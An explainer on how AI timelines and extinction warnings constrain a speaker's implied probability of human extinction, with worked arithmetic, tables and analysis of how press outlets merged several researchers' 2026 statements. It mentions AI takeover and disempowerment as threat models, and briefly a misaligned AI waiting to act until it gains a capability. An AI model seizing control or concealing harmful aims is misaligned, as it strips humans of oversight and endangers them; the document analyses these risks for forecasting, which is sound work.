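# What AI timelines imply about the probability of human extinction

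## Credences, timelines and the event being forecast

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence mostly concern when a powerful form of it will arrive and how much harm it will do, up to human extinction. Forecasts of its arrival are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI able to do nearly all the work humans can do, and they commonly give a year. Many warnings about harm come with no number or a very loose one. In September 2026, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic acknowledged what Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, called a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade.

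A forecast of when AGI will arrive and a warning that it may cause human extinction together limit what a person can consistently believe about the probability of extinction. Working out those limits takes a few ideas from probability and even more care about which event the person means. For example, a hypothetical speaker, Nora, says at the end of 2026, "AGI by about 2033, and it may well kill us all." She has named a capability, a rough date and an outcome, but has given no probabilities.

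### Stated and implied credence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. A person can hold one without a record of similar events. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* uses the example of a match between two teams that have never met. A fan who thinks team A is 20% likely to win might bet against A at 4 to 1, risking four dollars to gain one. The fan expects a 20% chance of losing four dollars and an 80% chance of winning one, so the bet breaks even on average.

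These estimates are imprecise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has published unusually detailed figures on AI risk, told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. A small mismatch between two of a person's estimates is therefore weak evidence of confusion, but a large one needs explaining. Sometimes the two estimates measure different things. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has given a figure above 50% as his independent impression of the risk, and 10 to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions.

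A stated credence is a probability the person has given outright. An implied credence is a probability, or more often a range, that follows from other things the person has said, with or without further premises. Nora has not stated a credence in extinction, so any credence attributed to her is implied. Words alone are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another.

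### A timeline is a whole distribution

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a given AI capability arrives. It gives a credence that the capability will have arrived by each date, such as the end of 2028 or the end of 2030. These credences cannot fall as the date gets later, but they need not reach 100%, because the person may think it possible that the capability never arrives.

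Most people report only the median of their timeline, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Suppose Nora's "about 2033" means her median is the end of 2033. Each column below uses invented figures to show a timeline she could hold with that median.

| AGI by the end of | Concentrated | Spread out | Soon, or much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| 2030 | 12% | 32% | 44% |
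| 2033 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 97% | 72% | 54% |
| 2050 | 99% | 85% | 60% |
| 2100 | 99% | 95% | 75% |

The columns agree in only one row. Nora's credence in AGI by the end of 2028 could be 1% or 30%, and her credence in AGI by 2050 could be nearly 100% or only 60%. The early rows limit the probability she can give to AGI causing extinction soon. If she holds the concentrated timeline, she cannot also give 5% to AGI having killed everyone by the end of 2028, because she gives only 1% to AGI existing by then. She could give it 5% if her credence in AGI by then were 30%.

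The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year. In the right-hand column the median is 2033, but the most likely year is 2027 or 2028. This confusion has arisen over *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that the median of the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already 2028 at publication, and that he had moved it to the end of 2029 by August 2025. In the same post, the group corrected press coverage that had mixed up its old and new forecasts, and conceded that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. Several newspapers had also mistaken a forecast based on the parameters of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland for Kokotajlo's own.

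A timeline also needs to name the capability being forecast. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns, among other things, the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could meet that definition and still be far from able to do nearly all human work, so a forecast date for one milestone can't be used as the date for the other.

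### Extinction and the events near it

"Kill us all" literally means extinction, the death of every human. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use this strict definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. They also distinguish extinction from a population's loss of the ability to reproduce. If a few hundred people survived but could not have children, humanity would not yet be extinct, and extinction might come decades after the disaster.

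Speakers often mean something wider, and the wider events relate to extinction in different ways.

| Event | Does it include extinction? | Could it happen with nobody killed? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: every human dies | Same event | No |
| More than half of all people die | Yes | No |
| At least a tenth of all people die | Yes | No |
| AI takeover: AI systems seize control from humans | Only where a takeover came first | Yes |
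| Disempowerment: humans permanently lose control over the future | Yes | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe: extinction, or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects | Yes | Yes |

Containment matters because no event can be more probable than an event that contains it. If Nora gives 15% to the death of more than half of humanity, her credence in extinction over the same period can be anything from 0 to 15%. Disempowerment contains extinction because an extinct humanity controls nothing, but it also includes futures in which no one is killed. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, describe people who stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing both their influence over civilization's course and any realistic means of regaining it.

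AI takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. A small group might use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, without any AI system taking control, or AI systems might take control and leave people alive. So a credence in takeover doesn't set an upper or lower bound on a credence in extinction from AI, though it does set an upper bound if we assume that AI could kill everyone only by taking over.

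The word "catastrophe" can also mislead because it sometimes excludes extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies the term "catastrophic" to risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Under that definition, a person could consistently give catastrophe a probability of 5% and extinction 10%.

Christiano's estimates vary considerably with the event being forecast. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gives his credence in an AI takeover as 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI (powerful enough to make human labour obsolete) at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in any way by then at 46%. Grey and Segerie use the 46% figure in a list introduced as being about extinction risk, though they warn that definitions of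 doom vary between estimates. A reader who takes 46% as Christiano's credence in extinction within those ten years will overstate it by more than a factor of two, since his own figures allow at most 20%.

### Horizon and condition

The horizon of a forecast is the date by which the event must happen to count. Nora gave a date for AGI but not for the killing. Her sentence is consistent with believing that everyone dies in 2034, or that AI systems gradually crowd people out until the last human dies in 2150. Some forecasters set the horizon by calendar date ("by 2050"). Others, like Christiano, count from an earlier event ("within ten years of powerful AI"), so the calendar date depends on when that event happens. Comparing the two kinds of forecast requires an estimate of when the earlier event will happen.

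A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. "It may well kill us all" is most naturally read as being about what AGI would do once it existed, so it bears on Nora's credence in extinction given AGI. Her unconditional credence in extinction from AGI by some date also has to account for the chance that AGI has not arrived by then, or has arrived but not yet caused extinction. If she holds the right-hand timeline in the table, that chance is large even for 2050.

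A forecast can also be conditional on policy. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard by Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Respondents gave the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60% band. AI researchers who were asked the same question in a 2023 survey, without that assumption, gave a median answer of 5%. Kestin and Soares list the assumption as one of several possible reasons for the gap; another is that people chose to come to an event with an alarming title. A respondent who expects governments to step in could answer 70% while holding a far lower unconditional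 credence. The question also covers disempowerment and sets no time horizon, so the 70% would not be a credence in extinction either.

Christiano gave an unconditional probability of 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and a conditional probability of about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He added that the condition of "no effort" is hard to define, because firms take some precautions just to make a product that works.

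### The shorthand "p(doom)"

Much of the public argument relies on a single figure, "P(doom)", which specifies none of this. This is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on the discussion forum LessWrong. It stayed within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and warnings from well-known scientists brought it into the press. Axios wrote in 2026 that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control.

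*Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists meanings of p(doom) that differ in horizon and condition: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI if AGI comes, or that we die shortly after superintelligence if that comes. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore report very different numbers. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Alice means disempowerment, while Bob means extinction and thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but acceptable. They nearly agree on the facts but never discuss whether disempowerment is acceptable, which is where they disagree.

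*Taboo P(doom)* traces the practice of grouping extinction with loss of control to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe, which covers both. It also says p(doom) can be read as the probability that a bad outcome is already inevitable, as in "we're doomed". That would be lower than the probability of a bad outcome for anyone who thinks the outcome still depends on what people do. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* accordingly tells readers to compare the figures with caution.

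Defenders of the shorthand reply that even a vague answer separates a person near 0.1% from a person near 50%, and that this difference often explains their disagreement over policy. Vague answers can sort people roughly, but they don't help in checking whether one person's number fits that person's timeline, because that depends mostly on the period the number covers and what it is conditional on. A commenter on another posting of King's essay suggested splitting the figure into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. The split at least separates the timeline from the danger, though both probabilities still need a date and "doom" still needs a definition.

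### What a statement commits its speaker to

A forecast entails a claim if the claim follows from it by logic and the rules of probability alone, so that accepting the forecast and denying the claim would be a contradiction. If Nora's median date for the arrival of AGI is the end of 2033, she gives a 50% chance that AGI won't exist by then, and so at most a 50% chance that AGI will have killed everyone by then. This limit applies only to AGI, so someone who thinks a malicious user could cause extinction with weaker AI may give a higher probability to extinction from AI of any kind.

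Other consequences follow only with an added assumption, a premise that the calculation needs but the speaker did not state. One such assumption was that "about 2033" is a median. Another usually concerns the delay between AGI and extinction. If AGI would cause extinction within a year or not at all, Nora's timeline and her credence in extinction given AGI determine her credence in extinction by 2040 quite closely. If extinction could take fifty years, that credence could still vary widely. Such an implied credence is Nora's only if she accepts the assumption, and anyone who reports it should also report the assumption.

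Many people who heard Nora would infer that she thinks we'll probably be dead by the mid-2030s. But she didn't say that, and her words allow a 10% credence in extinction given AGI, with the deaths spread over the rest of the century. The listeners may be right about what she thinks, and they could ask her, but they can't tell from her sentence alone.

Without the warning, her timeline permits an even wider range of extinction probabilities. With the spread-out column, she could set her credence in extinction from AGI by 2050 anywhere from 0 to 80% without breaking any rule of probability. Which extinction probabilities can the speaker consistently hold given a timeline, and what else would she have to believe to narrow them down?

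## What extinction claims in ordinary words commit a speaker to

A reader needs a probability to combine a warning with a timeline, but most public warnings contain only words such as "could" or "likely". In September 2026, three researchers at Anthropic issued warnings within a day of one another. The warnings included only one number between them, and parts of the press combined them into a single forecast.

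### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 after three years of helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act on human goals) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen "in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduced all three posts.

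| | Coxon | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | "The people building AI" | His own | "AI developers" |
| Event | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | Extinction or something similarly bad |
| Horizon | End of 2029 or 2030 | About September 2036 | A few years, unspecified |
| Strength | "could" | More than 10% | "could" |
| Stated condition | None | None | None |
| Credence in extinction by the horizon | Anything above 0 | Anything above 10% | Anything, even 0 if only the similarly bad outcomes could come so soon |

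The last row gives what the words allow when read strictly. Coxon's sentence reports other people's beliefs, so it doesn't fix his own credence. It also can't be true of everyone who builds AI. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) reported that Coxon complained in the same thread that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies that are more guarded about who believes what. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the sentiment common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

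Coxon may have meant that the deaths could come by the end of the decade, or that by then AI could be powerful enough to cause them, with the deaths following later or not at all. The second reading is a forecast about capability and doesn't imply any particular probability of extinction by 2030.

Hubinger's post is the only one of the three with a number, and the number is a lower limit, so it is consistent with a credence of 11% or 90%. A person who believed 90% would normally say so, so his figure is probably not far above 10%, though that is a guess. He wrote "we" when he said that Anthropic's researchers believe AI could kill all humans, but "I" when he gave the figure. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves.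 That would put most of the risk in the later part of his ten years.

Marks was posting in a personal capacity, and the event he describes includes more outcomes than the other two. "Similarly bad outcomes" presumably includes disempowerment, so he could think extinction alone is much less likely than the whole category.

### One headline, two forecasters

On September 10 the website Auton AI News published Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. The headline combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability and omits Hubinger's "more than". Neither man had made this forecast, and the body of the article reports their statements separately.

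Combining the two makes the forecast much stronger. Extinction by the end of 2029 can't be more probable than extinction by September 2036, and it can be far less probable. Someone who gives 12% to extinction by September 2036 and 0.5% to extinction by the end of 2029 would agree with Hubinger's post and reject the headline. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* did point out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning.

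The day after Chen's headline appeared, Coxon put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies don't get things in check, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). To accept Chen's headline as well, he would have to think that practically all of the ten-year risk falls before 2030. His figure is also conditional, so if he thinks the companies may well get things in check, and that this would lower the risk, his unconditional credence is below 10%.

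Other outlets made smaller changes. On the *PBS News Hour*, in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the presenter attributed a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon two days before the TMZ interview. In the same segment, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar changed Hubinger's "I" to "we". Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* combined Coxon's verb and Hubinger's time horizon in a single quotation. Maxwell's summary added a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post, that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger did write that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one, but that is more naturally read as a reason for his number than as a condition on it.

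These differences matter partly because so many people saw the claims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg also warned that repetition can make a claim seem plausible whether or not it is true, so the size of the audience is not evidence for it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took Hubinger's estimate as a threat.

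Even the plain "10%" meant different things to different audiences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observed that inside a lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people elsewhere hear it as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of disaster. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that journalists and other non-technical people take such a figure for an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. That is a fair complaint about how much weight a listener should give the number, but Hubinger has still told people what he believes and is committed to it, whether or not he has good grounds.

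### How people turn words into numbers

Intelligence analysts met the same difficulty in 1951, when an American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate at the CIA, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had taken it to mean something considerably lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

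Kent proposed a fixed scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, later adopted one of its own.

| Kent's term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | Likely | 66 to 100% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
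| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |

A published scale helps only if readers apply it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and said what probabilities they thought its authors meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions and varied a good deal from person to person, partly in line with their views on climate change.

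Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with over 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions while reading, and the other saw the numerical range printed next to the term in each sentence. People again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but the second group came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished the terms better. The pattern held across the samples.

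The subject was climate, and the readers were interpreting an institution with official definitions, which people talking about AI don't have. If the pattern holds for AI, readers will take extreme beliefs about extinction to be more moderate than they are. They will think a researcher who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 1%, is more worried than she is, and that one who calls it "very likely", meaning 97%, is less sure than she is.

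The phrases closest to the September warnings may be the vaguest. In *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) asked about 1,700 people to assign probabilities to common expressions. For "real possibility", most answers fell between about 20% and 80%, the same spread Kent had found among his colleagues.

### Whether "could" commits a speaker to anything

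"Could" has no percentage in Kent's scheme. He grouped it with "may", "might" and "possible", as words for events that might happen but to which an analyst can't assign odds. This supports an objection to reading anything into Coxon's sentence. An asteroid could also kill us all by the end of the decade. If "could" is true of any event that isn't impossible, a speaker could say the sentence while putting the chance at one in a billion, and it gives a listener no reason for alarm. Ramkumar came close to this reading on the *PBS News Hour* when he said of the researchers that "they're not saying it's a high probability necessarily", only that extinction is possible. Coxon's own phrasing was no firmer the next day, when he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that serious leaders in the industry "expect the potential for human extinction", which doesn't have to mean that they expect extinction.

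People choose which dangers to mention, so a listener may assume that a speaker who raises one urgently thinks it probable enough to be worth raising. An asteroid could hit us, for example, but people don't resign from their jobs to announce it. Coxon also said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". If danger here means the probability of extinction, he is committed to a higher credence in extinction from AI than from nuclear war or from engineered pandemics that don't involve AI. That sets a minimum for his credence, but someone who thinks a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors might put that minimum at a small fraction of 1%.

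Inferring a minimum probability of extinction from a speaker's urgency requires an assumption about how improbable a catastrophe must be before the speaker stops worrying about it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculated that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average over the possible outcomes. Someone who reasons this way has cause to be frightened by a 1% chance of extinction, and arguably by a much smaller one. Gowers also wrote that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. A person who believed the 1% figure and a person who believed the 30% figure would both say urgently that AI could kill us all, so the warning alone does not distinguish them.

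A few speakers have used "could" and also given a number. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within ten years. Coxon gave 10% for the same period. The title of Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the AI safety researcher cited earlier, includes the claim that "we could be 12 months away" from AIs that can overthrow the government. Patel's summary gives Christiano's probability as one in three, absent any slowdown. That figure is for a capability, not extinction, and Patel may have chosen the title himself. In these cases "could" went with figures from about 10% to 33%. Three cases prove little, especially since people whose figure is 0.5% are less likely to announce it, and less likely to make the news if they do.

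Listeners tend to read more into such words than the speaker is committed to. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) tested the related verb "can". Participants used it for the most extreme value in a range, such as the longest a battery might last, even when that value was rare. Yet people who were told that an outcome can happen judged it fairly probable. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) found that the effect is stronger for more severe outcomes. Participants imagined a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness. They took "possibly" to mean a higher probability for deafness, partly because they suspected the doctor of softening the news.

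Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", which suggests that they may understate their fears on purpose. Listeners normally assume that a speaker who says "could" believes less than "probably will", since otherwise he would have used the stronger words. If insiders do understate their fears, this inference is weaker for their public remarks, and a mild word no longer rules out a high credence.

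So the objection is right that "could" alone logically requires only a credence above zero. The context of the September statements makes a negligible credence implausible, and it would be strange to write what Coxon wrote while holding a credence of around one in a billion. But the context doesn't establish a credence as high as 10%. Hubinger committed himself to that figure by stating it, but his statement doesn't commit the unnamed builders in Coxon's sentence.

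### Conditional claims with no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. "Dies" is much stronger than "could die", and a fair reading is that the title expresses a credence of 90% or more. People say that things "will" happen without being certain of them, but an author who chose this title with a credence of 40% would be misleading readers.

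That high credence is conditional, and the title includes neither a date nor a claim that anyone will build superintelligence. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that everyone dies if anyone builds it in this way. Her credence in extinction from superintelligence is about 2% if she thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone ever does, and about 86% if she thinks the chance is 90%. She accepts the book's title equally in both cases. The first combination is coherent because the point of such a warning is to stop people from building superintelligence, and a person who expected a worldwide ban to hold could believe the title and still expect humanity to survive.

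Christiano made a weaker conditional claim in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. Axios reported that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds one without more robust alignment, and "if that happens then most people could die". "Expect" suggests that he puts the probability of losing control above one half if that condition is met. For the deaths, he wrote only "could", and "most people" rather than everyone. His statement therefore implies a high conditional probability of disempowerment but almost nothing about the probability of extinction.

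### "Years left"

TMZ introduced Coxon's interview by saying he was "telling us just how much time we have left". Taken at face value, his figure implies a 90% chance that humanity will still be alive after the ten years. The statement "We have ten years left" has at least four possible meanings, although it sounds more definite than a probability.

- **A median.** Extinction within ten years is as likely as not, so the speaker's credence in it is 50%.
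- **A median among the bad futures.** The speaker means that if AI kills us, it is as likely to do so within ten years as after. Someone who gives 20% to AI ever killing everyone then has a credence of 10% for the next ten years.
- **A most likely year.** The tenth year has a higher probability than any other single year. A speaker could give it 4%, give 1% to each of the other nineteen years in the next twenty, and give 77% to AI never killing everyone. The credence in extinction within ten years would be 13%.
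- **A lower limit.** Nothing so bad can happen for ten years, because the technology won't be ready. The credence for the period is then close to zero, and the sentence doesn't settle what follows.

A person can have a median of the first kind only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone at some point. If someone who thinks the chance is lower gives a number of years, that number must mean something other than a median date of extinction.

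"Years left" can also refer to a deadline for action. A campaigner may think governments have three years to regulate AI before it escapes their control, while extinction, if it comes, would be decades away. Asking the speaker "What probability do you give to everyone being dead by then?" distinguishes most of these meanings.

### "The most likely outcome is that everyone dies"

Calling extinction the most likely outcome means that it is more probable than any other single outcome, not necessarily that it is more probable than not. The probability this requires depends on how many outcomes the speaker has in mind. If the only outcomes are extinction and survival, extinction must be above 50%, but if there are four, it could be as low as just over 25%. For example, a speaker could give 30% to extinction, 25% to permanent disempowerment without extinction, 25% to a flourishing future and 20%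 to a world much like today's. Extinction would then be the most likely of the four outcomes, even though the speaker gives humanity a 70% chance of surviving.

"Most likely, everyone dies" means that everyone will probably die, which requires a probability above 50% however finely the speaker divides up the alternatives. "The most likely outcome is that everyone dies" can be true at a lower probability if the speaker divides survival into several outcomes. People rarely distinguish the two in conversation, so a listener should ask what the other outcomes are.

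In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that he and many other researchers expect that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current circumstances, is that literally everyone will die. Taken alone, this comparative claim would allow a credence of 30%, provided every other outcome was less likely. But he then ruled out a remote chance and added that "that is the obvious thing that would happen", which brings the claim close to certainty, though only if somebody builds such an AI.

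## Calculating an extinction probability from an arrival date

Suppose that Nora, who expects AGI "by about 2033", puts numbers on her warning. At the end of 2026 she gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2033. She thinks that AGI, if it arrives, has a 30% chance of eventually killing everyone. She hasn't said how likely it is that everyone will be dead by the end of 2036. Her three numbers limit the answers she can consistently give, but how much they do so depends on how long AGI would take to kill everyone and on whether an early AGI would be more dangerous than a late one.

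### The formula

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If Nora gives 80% to AGI ever arriving and 30% to it causing extinction if it arrives, her probability that AGI ever causes extinction is 80% × 30%, or 24%. This holds whether or not the two events are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki call such a product an accounting identity, so it is no evidence that the numbers being multiplied are right. They also warn that two things can occur together without one causing the other. If AGI arrived in 2032 and an asteroid killed everyone in 2035, extinction would have come after AGI but not because of it, so Nora's 30% must exclude such cases.

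A deadline makes the arrival date matter as well. AGI that arrived at the end of 2028 would have eight years to kill everyone by the end of 2036, while AGI that arrived in December 2036 would have a few weeks. The calculation therefore treats each possible year of arrival separately. With t for the year of arrival and T for the horizon, the probability that AGI causes extinction by T is the sum, over every year t up to T, of this product:

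P(AGI arrives in t) × P(it ever causes extinction, given arrival in t) × P(the delay is at most T − t, given arrival in t and extinction)

For example, Nora might give an 8% chance to AGI first arriving in 2029, a 30% chance to extinction if it does, and a 75% chance that the extinction, if it happens, is complete within seven years of AGI's arrival. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, which is how much a 2029 arrival contributes to her probability of extinction by 2036. She can add the contributions from different arrival years because AGI can first arrive in only one of them.

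The sum leaves out extinction caused by AI short of AGI. A credence in extinction from AI of any kind must also include P(extinction by T from AI short of AGI). If Nora puts this at 1% by 2036, her total by that year rises by one percentage point. In the examples that follow, this term is set to zero.

Forecasts that consider only an AI takeover also leave out some of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models takeovers by AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, and notes that accidents and deliberate misuse of such AI would add to the risk it calculates.

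### How the delay changes the answer

In the simplest case, the danger is 30% whenever AGI arrives, and extinction follows at once or not at all. Nora's credence in extinction by any date is then 30% of her credence in AGI by that date. Her credence in AGI by the end of 2033 is 50%, so her credence in extinction by then is 15%. She hasn't given a credence in AGI by the end of 2036, but it must be between 50% and 100%, so her credence in extinction by then is between 15% and 30%.

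If extinction takes exactly three years after AGI arrives, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2030 for everyone to be dead by the end of 2033. Her credence in extinction by the end of 2033 is therefore 25% × 30%, or 7.5%. For the end of 2036, it is 50% × 30%, or 15%. The 2036 figure is now a single number rather than a range because it depends on her credence in AGI by 2033, which she has given.

| Delay from AGI to extinction | Extinction by end of 2033 | Extinction by end of 2036 |
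|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 to 30% |
| Exactly three years | 7.5% | 15% |
| Exactly five years | 0 to 7.5% | 7.5 to 15% |
| Exactly ten years | 0 | 0 |
| Could be anything | 0 to 15% | 0 to 30% |

If the delay between AGI's arrival and extinction could be any length, a timeline gives only an upper bound on the probability of extinction by a given date. Nora could believe that AGI has a 30% chance of ending humanity, that it will probably arrive by 2033, and that there is almost no chance of extinction by 2036, if she thinks the process would take decades. If she also gives a 60% probability to AGI arriving by the end of 2036, the upper bound on extinction by then falls from 30% to 18%.

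The formula doesn't require a fixed delay, and few people believe in one. If half of the extinctions would come immediately and half after five years, her answer for 2036 is the average of the first and third rows, about 11 to 22.5%. Growiec and Prettner describe ways extinction could come well after a takeover. A risk that had been building up might be realised by chance, or a misaligned AI might act only when it learned something or gained a capability.

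Forecasters rarely give a distribution for the delay. Scott Alexander came close in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His delay runs from AGI to a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years, 50% that it is less than ten and 75% that it is less than fifty. He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity.

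If his dates mean the ends of years and the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, these figures imply a chance of about 19% to 37.5% that the point of no return comes by the end of 2037. The lower bound is the sum of two cases. AGI by the end of 2027 would leave at least ten years for the delay, which contributes at least 25% × 50%, or 12.5%. AGI between 2028 and 2034 would leave at least three years, which contributes at least 25% × 25%, or about 6%. The upper bound uses the largest values his figures allow. If the 20% doesn't depend on the date either, his figures imply a chance of about 4 to 7.5% that by the end of 2037 humanity will be at the mercy of AIs that want it gone. His probability of extinction by this route by the end of 2037 therefore can't exceed 7.5%, and it could be much lower, since the killing might come later.

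A commenter on Astral Codex Ten applied this kind of arithmetic to a related forecast. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI. The commenter multiplied this by the 25% chance of AGI by 2027, got one in sixteen for 2030, and proposed to bet at those odds. Even if the two forecasts are independent, one in sixteen is a minimum, because AGI in 2028 followed by a two-year delay would also count. Someone in the thread also argued that Alexander should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. This follows only if jobs disappear steadily after AGI arrives, rather than mostly at the end of the delay.

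### Working backwards

A person's credence in extinction and their AI timeline together imply a minimum for how dangerous they think AGI is. For example, someone might give 10% to extinction by the end of 2036 and 60% to AGI by then. If only AGI could kill everyone, all of the 10% falls within the 60%, so by their estimates, AGI that arrives by the end of 2036 has at least a 10/60 chance of causing extinction, or about 17%.

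The 17% is a minimum if AGI accounts for all of the 10%, because some AGIs that arrive by 2036 may kill everyone only after that date. If half of the extinctions would come that late, the figure doubles to 33%. If weaker AI accounts for two points of the 10%, the figure falls to 8/60, or 13%. The 17% also covers only AGI that arrives by 2036. Somebody who expects later AGI to be safe, and is 95% sure that AGI will come eventually, could put the probability of extinction given AGI at any date as low as 10.5%.

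In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade but no AI timeline. The same division shows what that figure would require.

| Credence in AGI within the decade | Minimum credence in extinction given that AGI |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

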